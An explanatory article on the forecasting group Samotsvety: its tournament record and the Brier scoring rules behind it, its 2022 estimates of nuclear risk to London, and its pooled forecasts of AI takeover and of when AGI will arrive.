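# Samotsvety Forecasting: its members and their AI catastrophe forecasts

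## Who the forecasters are and how they earned their record

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small international group of forecasters who put probabilities on world events. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a three-person team in a public forecasting tournament, won the 2020 and 2021 seasons, and invited others to join them. The group then turned to larger questions. In 2022 it published estimates of the risk of nuclear war and of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and journalists and bloggers quoted them widely. (The name also belongs to a Soviet band, as Samotsvety jokes on its front page.)

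Nobody can check a forecast of nuclear war or AI catastrophe against a long run of past cases. Readers who trust the group's numbers rely largely on its members' success on other questions, so it matters what those questions were and how the scoring worked.

### From three teammates to a group

The tournament ran on the website CSET-Foretell. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched the site as a pilot to gather volunteers' probabilities on what CSET's *Future Indices* calls "specific, near-term questions" in technology and security policy. The site later became INFER. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a University of Maryland laboratory ran it with the software company Cultivate Labs, on a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Participants choose which questions to answer,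 enter a probability for each and revise it as news comes in.

Sempere described the team's routine in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*. Each week the three chose two questions and researched them separately. They rarely reached the same probability and spent about an hour on Sundays arguing over the difference. Yagudin runs a research consultancy, Arb Research. Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Lifland did some AI research as an undergraduate and worked at Ought, a non-profit research lab, on applying AI to open-ended reasoning. He recalls in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he started forecasting in 2020 because of COVID-19.

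Lifland says the founders looked for people with strong records and sensible comments. They found most of them on Good Judgment Open, the public site of Good Judgment, the company that awards the title "superforecaster" to its most accurate forecasters. A few came from INFER and from Metaculus, another public forecasting site. Others joined through social connections, which Lifland acknowledged tilted the group somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and whose members commonly worry about AI. Of the eleven members who forecast AI risk in 2022, six had been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. That background matters much more for a question about AI than for one about a corporate merger.

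Samotsvety's *Team achievements* now lists sixteen people. Among those who joined the founders:

- Molly Hickman, a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute
- Jonathan Mann, who works in finance
- Juan Cambeiro, a public health student who came first in a COVID-19 tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency
- Gregory Lewis, a former public health doctor now in biosecurity
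- Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher by training
- Jared Leibowich, a data scientist
- Tolga Bilge, a mathematics student
- Vidur Kapur, who has degrees in medicine and public health
- Alex Lyzhov, a doctoral student in machine learning who forecasts mainly on AI

Eight of the sixteen hold the superforecaster title. None of the three founders does.

### How the platform keeps score

Forecasting sites grade probabilities with the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines its simplest form as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 20% to one that does not, and 70% to another that does not. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, and the average is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Lower scores are better, and because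 the gaps are squared, one confident miss raises the score more than several small errors.

Cultivate Labs, whose software runs INFER and Good Judgment Open, adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", which doubles the score. Scores on those sites therefore run from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.5.

A raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a person chose to answer, since some are nearly settled from the start. The relative Brier score compares the forecaster with other people on the same question. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula that Cultivate Labs uses:

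relative score = (1/T) × Σ (own Brier score that day − median forecaster's Brier score that day)

T is the number of days the question was open, and the sum runs over the days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Suppose an event happens after the forecaster gave it an 80% chance throughout and the median forecaster gave it 60%. Their daily scores are 0.08 and 0.32, so the relative score is −0.24, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the median. If the forecaster had joined halfway through, the relative score would be −0.12.

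The leaderboards then add these scores up, so answering more questions enlarges a lead. INFER calls its accuracy score "cumulative", and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe CSET-Foretell in the same way. They say good forecasters score about −0.05 or better per question. At −0.05 per question, a forecaster reaches −1 after twenty questions and −3 after sixty without becoming any more accurate.

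A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can still gain by answering many of them and copying the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two get simple Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the copier gets 0.36. If it does not happen, they average 0.20 and the copier gets 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the copier comes out 0.04 ahead either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this advantage holds generally when forecasters are compared with other people's average score. Schuler and colleagues say the actual benchmark is the median, for which there is no such guarantee, but copying the crowd will still often beat it.

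### The record in numbers

The founders' team won the first two seasons. The figures for 2021 have changed since the group first published them. The second row below comes from Samotsvety's *Team achievements* as it stood in September 2022, and the third row comes from the current version.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" | Individual ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
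| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given | 5th, 6th, 7th |
| 2021 (September 2022 figures) | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 | 1st, 3rd, 4th |
| 2021 (current figures) | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th |

Samotsvety doesn't explain the change. Some questions from the 2021 season probably resolved later and changed the totals. The current list also gives four ranks for a team of three. The extra one appears to be Hickman's, since her own entry lists her as fourth that season.

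In March 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that the group had won "by an absolutely obscene margin". He quoted a claim that it was about twice as good as the next team on relative Brier score. That claim rests on the 2021 season, when the group scored −2.43 and the next team −1.039, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio does not mean much, and it does not mean the group had half the error, because zero on this scale is the median forecaster's score. If the runner-up had matched the median, the ratio would have made the winner infinitely better. The same calculation gives almost 15 for 2020, and 3.7 for 2021 on the current figures. Still, the team was clearly ahead in both seasons.

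It is harder to say how much of the lead came from volume. The team's published score of −0.912 looks more like an average of its members' scores than a sum. Hickman came eighth in 2020 with −0.529, and the three founders finished above her, so their scores alone should add up to below −1.5. If the team score is an average, a team would gain nothing from having more members, though it would still gain from forecasting more.

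Two facts suggest that volume doesn't fully explain the group's record. Samotsvety reports that it also held first place in 2022, after cutting back its participation. The members' scores on Good Judgment Open are averages, so answering more questions does not inflate them. Samotsvety lists scores (lower is better) of 0.185 for Yagudin against a median of 0.275, 0.206 for Sempere against 0.29, 0.23 for Lifland against 0.301, and 0.156 for Mann against 0.246. All twelve members with a listed score beat the median, by between 18% and 37%.

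These results are good, but the median user of a free public website is not hard to beat. The founders also picked many of the later members because they already had scores like these, so the scores are not independent evidence that the founders chose well. A harder comparison is available only for Lifland. In 2022, another forecaster looked at his Metaculus record and judged him about level with the site's pooled community forecast, slightly worse at the moment questions closed and better over the whole time they were open. That is a strong result for one person, because crowds usually beat most of their members.

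### What the record leaves open

One difficulty lies in the scoring rule itself. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Sempere and Lawsen showed that the Cultivate Labs rule fails this test, because a question that resolves early counts everyone who was active as having been there for its full length. They imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks; failing that, the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster who enters p for those two weeks, and 0 afterwards, wants to minimise

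0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and the minimum lies at p = 74%. Somebody who believes 10% does best by entering 74%.

Their example of a forecaster chasing points is Yagudin. On a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, he remarked that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points. A "no" could only come years later, and he added that "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". They acknowledge in a footnote that one of them is on a team with Yagudin and does not fully share his outlook. Sempere deserves credit for publishing a critique of the rule under which he was winning. Every competitor faced the same temptation, and one comment is weak evidence of how often Yagudin gave in to it. Still, leaderboard rankings partly reflect skill at earning points rather than skill at forecasting.

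The choice of questions also adds noise to forecasters' scores. Schuler and colleagues argue that scores measure skill reliably only when everyone answers every question, which almost never happens. Scores on small sets of questions are even less reliable. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a Good Judgment Open user describes finishing anywhere from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile, depending on the set. A few questions can also account for most of a forecaster's score. On four questions that closed in February 2022, the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists Lifland's scores as −0.188 for whether NVIDIA would acquire the chip designer Arm, −0.130 for whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and within 0.002 of zero for each of two questions on Chinese military activity.

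Much of the group's reputation depends on a single event, the invasion of Ukraine. It raised Lifland's INFER score and put Samotsvety fourth on the betting site Insight Prediction, a rank the group itself attributes to one large bet. It is also part of Lifland's case against the superforecasters, discussed below.

All four of those questions had deadlines within about a year, as CSET had intended. The four-year antitrust question was unusual, and Yagudin's remark shows how poorly a tournament motivates people to care about distant answers. So the record covers short-range forecasting on security and technology.

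The team's record is also mostly that of three people. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes Vox as reporting that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belong to the group, with a wider gap between them and fifth place than between fifth and tenth. Those four are the three founders and Hickman. The forecasts that made the group known outside the tournament combine estimates from a larger and changing set of members, and the team's −2.43 does not measure the accuracy of that larger set.

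### Better than superforecasters?

Lifland nevertheless made a stronger claim in 2022. In a list of how much weight he gave to different sources of AI risk forecasts, he wrote that he was fairly confident, from personal experience, that Samotsvety was better than superforecasters, though he acknowledged that he was biased. When a reader asked whether he meant on particular topics or in general, he replied that he meant in general, though probably especially on AI.

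Lifland's main evidence was INFER, where he, Yagudin and Sempere held three of the top four places and no superforecaster had done better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a cumulative leaderboard a superforecaster who answers a dozen questions brilliantly will finish behind a good forecaster who answers a hundred. Lifland did not say how many questions the superforecasters had attempted.

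He also pointed to two pooled superforecaster predictions that he had criticised in advance. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, and Lifland put it at 55%. Their simple Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.30, a large gap but on only one question. Even Lifland thought an invasion slightly less likely than not, and the Metaculus forecast was close to his. For the Delta wave of COVID-19, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a seven-day figure for cases would pass 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. Lifland thought 2% was far too low, but the figure peaked at about 150,000, and he himself called this weak evidence.

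One reader was not persuaded, having forecast the same wave and found it easy, which suggested to them that the superforecasters' miss was atypical. Anyone who looks for mistakes by a group, even an elite one, will find some. A proper comparison would choose the questions beforehand and score both sides on all of them.

A superforecaster who joined the discussion was more sympathetic to Lifland's view. This person wrote that superforecasters do not always try as hard as they could, because nobody rewards them for researching every question deeply. Samotsvety seemed to this person close to ideal in its members' effort, but it lacked the diversity of Good Judgment and Metaculus and their more sophisticated methods of combining forecasts. If that is right, Samotsvety's advantage comes as much from hours spent per question as from talent, and it would shrink wherever members had little time.

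Lifland agreed that a test on questions chosen in advance would be better, but noted that it would be hard to run with existing data because most superforecaster predictions are private and the public dashboard showed only about five at a time. He said he would welcome a tournament between the two groups, but Samotsvety's list of achievements does not include one.

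## How the group pools its judgements, and its 2022 nuclear forecasts

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London wondered whether to leave in case of a nuclear attack. Samotsvety's members tried to answer them with a numerical estimate of the risk. They wrote down exactly what they were forecasting, split it into steps, estimated each step, pooled their answers and compared the result with other people's estimates. They did this in March 2022 and again in October, both times publishing enough detail for readers to redo most of the calculations.

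### Defining and splitting the question

In March, Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters to estimate the risk of dying in the next month from a nuclear explosion in London. Five were members of the group. The other three were Daniel Filan, a forecaster who goes by belikewater, and Gregory Lewis, who has since joined.

The answer would be zero if no bomb hit London that month, and otherwise the share of Londoners killed, reduced to reflect how many reasonable people would have left on seeing the warning signs. The forecast therefore describes the risk to an alert person who is ready to leave, which is lower than the risk to an average Londoner.

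The group then broke the question into four steps, borrowing roughly from an earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton:

- NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war within the month
- a nuclear weapon hits central London, if that happens
- an alert person fails to get out beforehand, if London is hit
- that person dies

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole chain. People find it hard to judge a risk of a few in a million, but they can argue sensibly about whether a step's probability is nearer 20% or 60%. Splitting the question also shows which steps forecasters disagree on.

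The probability of the first step is the hardest to estimate, because NATO and Russia have never fought a nuclear war. Sempere published the simple model he used, which relies on Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n years, the chance of it happening next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting from 1953 gives 1/71, or 1.4% a year and about 0.12% a month. He then halved the monthly figure to 0.06%, commenting that Laplace "tends to overestimate stuff". The group's pooled figure was 0.067%. The halving is a guess, though it may well be sensible, and it makes every later number in his model half as large.

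### Pooling the answers

The group combined forecasts with a trimmed geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. With n forecasts in order from lowest (p₁) to highest (pₙ), the method drops p₁ and pₙ and computes

O = [ p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃) × … × pₙ₋₁/(1 − pₙ₋₁) ]^(1/(n − 2))

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

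In October, for example, Samotsvety (2022) asked seven people for the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and they answered 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8% and 7%. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves five forecasts, whose odds are 0.0417, 0.0204, 0.0989, 0.0870 and 0.0753. The fifth root of their product is 0.0560, which converts to a probability of 0.0560/1.0560, or 5.3%.

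Other ways of pooling the same seven answers give quite different results. The last two columns show what happens if one of the extreme forecasters changes their mind.

| Method | Result | If 0.1% had been 0.01% | If 27% had been 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Untrimmed geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Plain average | 8.2% | 8.1% | 6.2% |

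The plain average suits a case where one of the seven is right and nobody knows which. It barely changes with how low the low forecasts are, and nearly half of the 8.2% comes from the one person who said 27%. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so moving from 0.1% to 0.01% counts as a big change of opinion. That is right only if the person at 0.01% based the number on knowledge and didn't just type something tiny without much thought. With this method, news that doubles every forecaster's odds also doubles the pooled odds, so the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling.

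Trimming drops the highest and lowest answers, on the assumption that each is more likely to be a mistake than an insight. How extreme those two answers are doesn't affect the result, but their presence still matters slightly, because without them the next highest and lowest would be dropped instead.

Evidence from ordinary questions slightly favours the geometric mean of odds. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the plain average, both with extra weight on recent forecasts. The choice of method matters far more for the nuclear forecasts, which had probabilities close to zero and only seven or eight forecasters, compared with the dozens typical of the Metaculus questions.

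### March 2022: the risk to a Londoner

The pooled answers to the four steps were 0.067%, 18%, 25% and 78%:

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.0000235

The published figure was 24 micromorts, which differs slightly because of rounding. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left to live has about 438,000 hours, so a risk of 24 micromorts means an expected loss of roughly ten hours. The group judged that most people would lose more than ten hours to missed work and hassle if they left London, and it did not recommend evacuating. It put the risk at 12 to 16 micromorts for San Francisco and most other major cities.

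The individual forecasts ran from 7 to 61 micromorts without the highest and lowest, and from 0.0001 to 112.5 with them, a factor of about a million. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) puts the full spread higher, at seven orders of magnitude, and cites it as evidence of how much expert forecasters disagree about nuclear use. Including the two extremes would have cut the pooled estimate from 24 micromorts to 3.1, a factor of about eight, whereas trimming changed the October example by only about a third. I think the group was right to trim, because a forecast of 0.0001 micromorts implies more confidence about nuclear war than anyone could justify.

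 The pooled figure still depends heavily on that choice.

The group also compared its estimate with other people's. Hilton's was about ten times higher, mostly because he thought a nuclear exchange was about four times as likely. Clay Graubard, a forecaster who was following the war closely, gave a 3% chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine and a 55% chance of that then spreading to NATO. Samotsvety considered this broadly in line with its own estimate of 0.8% a year for a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange. But Graubard's ranges were 1% to 8% and 10% to 90%, which multiply to a range of 0.1% to 7.2%, so almost any estimate would have been consistent with his. Filan estimated about 100 micromorts in a separate write-up, and the group had already included his forecasts in its pool.

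### Scoblic's criticism

The most detailed criticism came from J. Peter Scoblic, a researcher at the think tank New America who had worked on nuclear arms control in the US Senate. He was reluctant to put numbers on nuclear war, but did so to find out where he and the group disagreed. He started with conventional war, because NATO and Russia have at least a history of avoiding that. He gave a 5% chance that within a year a conventional war would kill at least 100 troops, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplied together, these give 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month.

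| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| London hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Alert person unable to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Person dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Samotsvety misquotes him in its October post, giving 5% as his monthly chance of a nuclear exchange and so a 3.2% chance of London being hit, when his own figures imply about 0.07%. Scoblic and Mandel (2022), in turn, misreported the group's 0.8% in a CNN article as the chance of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023. Samotsvety later pointed out that the figure was an annualised chance of any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person.

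Scoblic pointed out a factual error in the group's reasons for a low starting point. One reason was "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but the article it linked to was about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. He argued that relations had since become less stable, as most US–Russian arms control treaties had collapsed.

Scoblic's main objection was to the 18% chance that London would be hit once NATO and Russia were exchanging nuclear fire, which implies that the two sides would probably manage to stop. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War over whether they could, with hardly any data. Scoblic thought 50% was a reasonable starting point and raised it to 65%, partly because each side has an incentive to fire before it loses its weapons. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said that an annual exercise always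 ended in global nuclear war. That is weak evidence, since an exercise for nuclear forces may well be scripted to end that way.

Yagudin and Sempere replied that two adjustments would close most of the gap. They said their forecast was for readers who had planned when to leave, and that Scoblic had underestimated how many of those readers would get out in time. Scoblic had read the question as about people who leave only after a nuclear war has begun, and he largely accepted their reply. Using the group's 25% chance of not getting out in time would lower his forecast from 370 micromorts to about 130, close to the group's highest individual forecast.

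Their other adjustment was less convincing. The researcher Luisa Rodríguez had averaged several estimates of the yearly chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange and got 0.38%. Yagudin and Sempere pointed out that the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%, and Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate a bit. But he got his 1.25% by multiplying 5% by 25%, a calculation that doesn't use Rodríguez's average.

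Neither adjustment resolves the largest disagreement, over whether London would be hit. Yagudin and Sempere argued that ignorance doesn't have to mean 50%. Someone who knew nothing, they said, would give 25% to each of four possible outcomes (a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation to places like London), and both sides' wish to survive should push the last one lower. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one draws up the list. Adding "containment on one battlefield" and "containment in one region" lowers the chance of escalation without anybody having learned anything. He was right, though the same objection applies equally to his own 50%. The Carnegie Endowment researchers later ran three workshops with forecasters and nuclear experts, and found that the participants also disagreed profoundly about how escalation works.

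Scoblic also disliked the units, because he thought that measuring nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours trivialised it and would put policymakers off. The group, however, was writing for individuals deciding whether to leave town, for whom hours are a useful unit. Scoblic agreed with the group on the practical question of whether to leave. He lived a few blocks from the White House, wasn't suggesting evacuation, and said he would happily attend a conference in London.

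The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through similar steps in *Ukraine Post #8* and put the risk for the next month at about 100 micromorts, between the two. He was suspicious of this answer because it looked so reasonable.

### The October update

By October, Ukraine was retaking territory and Russia had announced that it was annexing parts of the country. Seven forecasters took part this time, and only four of them had taken part in March. They also broke the forecast into different steps, starting with whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

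| Step | Up to a month for each step | Up to a year for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| London hit | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

Because each step could take up to a month, the 0.02% covers one to three months. The group guessed that staying in London would shorten a reader's life expectancy by between 2 and 300 hours. It advised leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which, on these figures, would raise the chance of London being hit to about 0.36%.

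The forecasters' reasons were mostly about Putin. One did not want to repeat the mistake of superforecasters who had failed to foresee the invasion, partly because they relied too much on certain base rates. Another thought that using a nuclear weapon would gain Putin little on the battlefield and alienate neutral countries such as India, but also cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open against going below 5% when a decision depends on one person. The same forecaster was uneasy because building up from base rates, the usual technique and a large part of what the group's members had practised in tournaments, was less applicable here.

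In the first version of the update, the group left out the last forecaster's estimate. It found the error after a reader noticed that a pooled figure didn't seem to follow from its inputs. The group published corrected numbers on 4 October and acknowledged that, with so few people, the results were fairly sensitive to each person's estimate.

As a check, the group also directly estimated the chance of London being hit in October. The pooled estimate was 0.066%, more than three times the 0.02% from multiplying the steps. Sempere thought the direct estimate should have been lower, since it allowed only one month for all the steps. It did include strikes on London without Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, such as an accidental launch, but the forecasters put that risk at only 0.006% for October.

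Assuming that Samotsvety listed the forecasters in the same order each time, three of the seven gave direct answers within a factor of two of the product of their own steps. The other four gave answers between 8 and 48 times that product. People seem unable to tell 2 in 10,000 from 7 in 10,000 by intuition, and even skilled forecasters pick a number that feels small. Sempere considered a threefold gap fairly normal for events below 1%, and gave more weight to the figure from multiplying the steps.

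He was probably right to, but multiplying compounds errors. If the estimate for each of three steps is twice as high as it should be, the product is eight times as high as it should be. The result also depends on the order of operations. The group pooled the forecasts for each step and then multiplied, dropping a different pair of forecasters at each step. Multiplying each person's answers first and then pooling gives about 0.012%. On the last step, whether London would be hit once the conflict had spread, the answers ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%, so the group was as divided over escalation as the strategists Scoblic had described.

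### How far the forecast moved

In March the group's figures had implied a 0.012% chance of London being hit within a month, so the October figure was nearly double that. Sempere worried about the change. A good forecast of a fixed event should be a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. Someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. He felt that the size of the update showed the group had failed to allow for how much things might change, and that they should give probabilities closer to 50%.

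Other members replied that the March forecast had covered only March, and that events might have taken one of the worst 10–20% of possible paths. Their argument was stronger, at least on the corrected numbers. A forecast that starts at 0.012% can reach 0.02% as much as 60% of the time and still be a perfect martingale. The October figure also covered a longer period and came from a largely different set of people. Sempere also regretted not deferring more to a former senior US official who had told him there was a 20% chance of Russia using nuclear weapons by the end of the year.

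Other forecasts from that month gave similar probabilities of nuclear use in Ukraine. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022) records a crowd forecast of 7.7% for the month from 6 October, on a broader question that included tests. On 17 October the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation that shared about two forecasters with Samotsvety, published an estimate in UnHerd (2022) of a 9% chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe by the end of April 2023, or about 1.3% for each 30 days. Two days later Samotsvety told readers that its own estimates seemed out of date and pointed them to the Swift Centre's. Sempere wrote in his *Forecasting Newsletter for October 2022* (2022) that the probability now seemed much lower because the strategic situation had become clearer.

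### Why the lack of a strike proves little

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine or against London since then, which fits the group's forecasts and Scoblic's almost equally well. London's chance of getting through March without being hit was 99.988% on the group's figures and 99.93% on his. Someone who initially found the two equally believable should now favour the group by 50.01% to 49.99%. It would take more than three centuries of equally tense months, all without a strike, to make the group's figure ten times as credible as his.

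The forecast of 16% for Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a year is a little easier to test. One of the seven forecasters had said 0.5%. The year passed without nuclear use, which should move an undecided reader only to about 54% in favour of that person's forecast over the pooled one. Scoring rules don't help, since after a single non-event the lowest forecast always gets the best Brier score, however careless the reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in advance, calling scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless here". Forecasts from larger studies will take even longer to test. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045.

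Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues against putting numbers on the risk, because even a team of superforecasters needs a good base rate, which doesn't exist here, and there is no way to settle whose subjective estimate is right. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. The article prefers relative claims, such as "very likely" or "more likely than yesterday". It is right that the estimates can't be checked against outcomes, but a Londoner deciding whether to leave in March 2022 had to weigh the risk against the drawbacks of going, and "very unlikely" covers both the group's estimate, which implied an expected loss of about ten hours of life, and Scoblic's, which implied nearly a week.

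## The forecasts of AI catastrophe and of when AGI will arrive

Samotsvety's best-known AI forecasts come from a survey that Lifland sent to the group in September 2022. He had just reviewed the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and mentioned that the other members took AI risk more seriously than he had expected. A reader asked for their numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had separately asked for three forecasts. Eleven members answered all five survey questions, and Lifland pooled their answers with the same trimmed method the group had used for its nuclear war forecasts.

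### The 2022 survey

The last column gives a separate result for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

| Question | Condition | All eleven | Range | The five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% |
| Transformative AI (TAI) by 2100 | No catastrophe before TAI | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% |
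| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | None | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |

TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. APS-AI is the researcher Joe Carlsmith's term for AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands what power would let it do. Under the FTX Foundation's definition, AGI has arrived once AI has transformed the world about as much as it would if it could do all human work cheaply. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

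These figures can't simply be multiplied together, because they rest on different assumptions. The 25% for takeover already allows for the chance that powerful AI never arrives, so multiplying it by 81% would count that chance twice. The 38% assumes AGI by 2070, so it can't be multiplied by the 73%, which is for AGI by 2100. The group gave no figure for AGI by 2070, but it should lie between 32% and 73%, which would put the chance of AGI by 2070 followed by an existential catastrophe between 12% and 28%. That range isn't comparable with the 25% because it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070, sets no deadline for the catastrophe, and includes disasters other than takeover, such as people using AI to impose a permanent tyranny.

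Trimming mattered much less here than it had for nuclear war. If the published range shows the two forecasts Lifland dropped, putting them back would raise the takeover figure only from 25% to 27%. The width of the range is a bigger problem, since one member thought a takeover very unlikely and another thought it close to certain. Lifland told a reader that such spreads are common on hard questions, and that a narrow one would have made him suspect herding. His own forecast was 35%, but he could imagine ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought.

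### What the forecasters had read, and where they came from

Most of the eleven forecasters had read Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which splits the path to disaster into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10%. The group discussed his report section by section over several weekly meetings, though members short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a talk. About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI.

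Lifland published the AI forecasts without the reasoning behind them because the members had no time to write it up, so readers can't tell why one person answered 3% and another 91.5%. The nuclear forecasts did include reasoning, which let Scoblic find a factual error and see which step he disagreed with.

The forecasters had also spent weeks discussing the same report, so their answers are not eleven independent opinions. Simple anchoring on Carlsmith's number doesn't explain the result, because the group's estimate was well above his, even allowing for the extra thirty years. But if the report omitted something important, they could all easily have missed it. Samotsvety calculated the separate figures for the five because Lifland wanted to reduce concern about this kind of bias.

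The five were slightly more confident than the whole group that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, but much less worried about what would follow. The whole group's 25% forecast for takeover includes the five's answers, so if one ignores the trimming, the other six must have averaged roughly 40%, compared with 14% for the five.

That is a big gap, but it comes from very few people. If Lifland trimmed the smaller group as he trimmed the larger one, each figure in the last column is based on three forecasts. The five were not complete outsiders either, since one already sympathised with the movement and several became more involved after joining Samotsvety. The split shows that the headline figure depends a lot on who was in the group, but not whether the other six were biased or had simply thought about AI for longer.

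### The January 2023 update

Four months later, the research organisation Epoch asked the group for a new estimate of when AGI would arrive, and eight members supplied forecasts. Samotsvety (2023) used a new definition based on the Turing test, in which judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell them apart. AGI would arrive when somebody developed a system that could pass an adversarial version of the test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge, with experts on hand to consult. In an adversarial test, the judges try hard to identify the machine and the people try hard to prove they are human. To pass, the machine must convince at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the people.

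| Forecast | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 31% | 20%, 40% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44%, 75% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 81% | 67%, 93% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 10% | 2026 | 2025, 2028 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2041 | 2034, 2060 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 90% | 2164 | 2075, 2250 |

These are simple averages. Two late answers make the average 50% date later, and the median is 2038. The 90% date excludes two forecasters who gave no date because they thought some other catastrophe might prevent AGI.

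In September, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. Four months later, it gave a 50% chance by 2041. The group described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", which understates a rise of 18 percentage points.

Some of the rise may come from the new definition. A machine might pass the test but change little because of regulation or high running costs. Samotsvety acknowledged that, conversely, judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable. To avoid arguments over such cases, the group told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

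The members also changed their minds. At least six of the eight had answered the earlier survey. Since then, they had used the latest AI systems and had more time to think, and Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions in OpenAI. Some still gave weight to simple statistical rules such as Laplace's, but the group now relied more on imagining progress year by year, including how a war over Taiwan would affect it.

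Nobody published answers to both definitions from the same people on the same day, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. One comparison suggests that the definition mattered. In the same month, Sempere put the chance that APS-AI, the kind of AI in Carlsmith's argument, would be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 40%, while all eight forecasters gave AGI under the new Turing-test definition at least an even chance by 2060. Sempere is among the people Samotsvety thanked for discussing the question or submitting forecasts. If he was one of the eight, he thought AGI under the new definition was considerably more likely than APS-AI.

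### The 2026 and 2030 figures today

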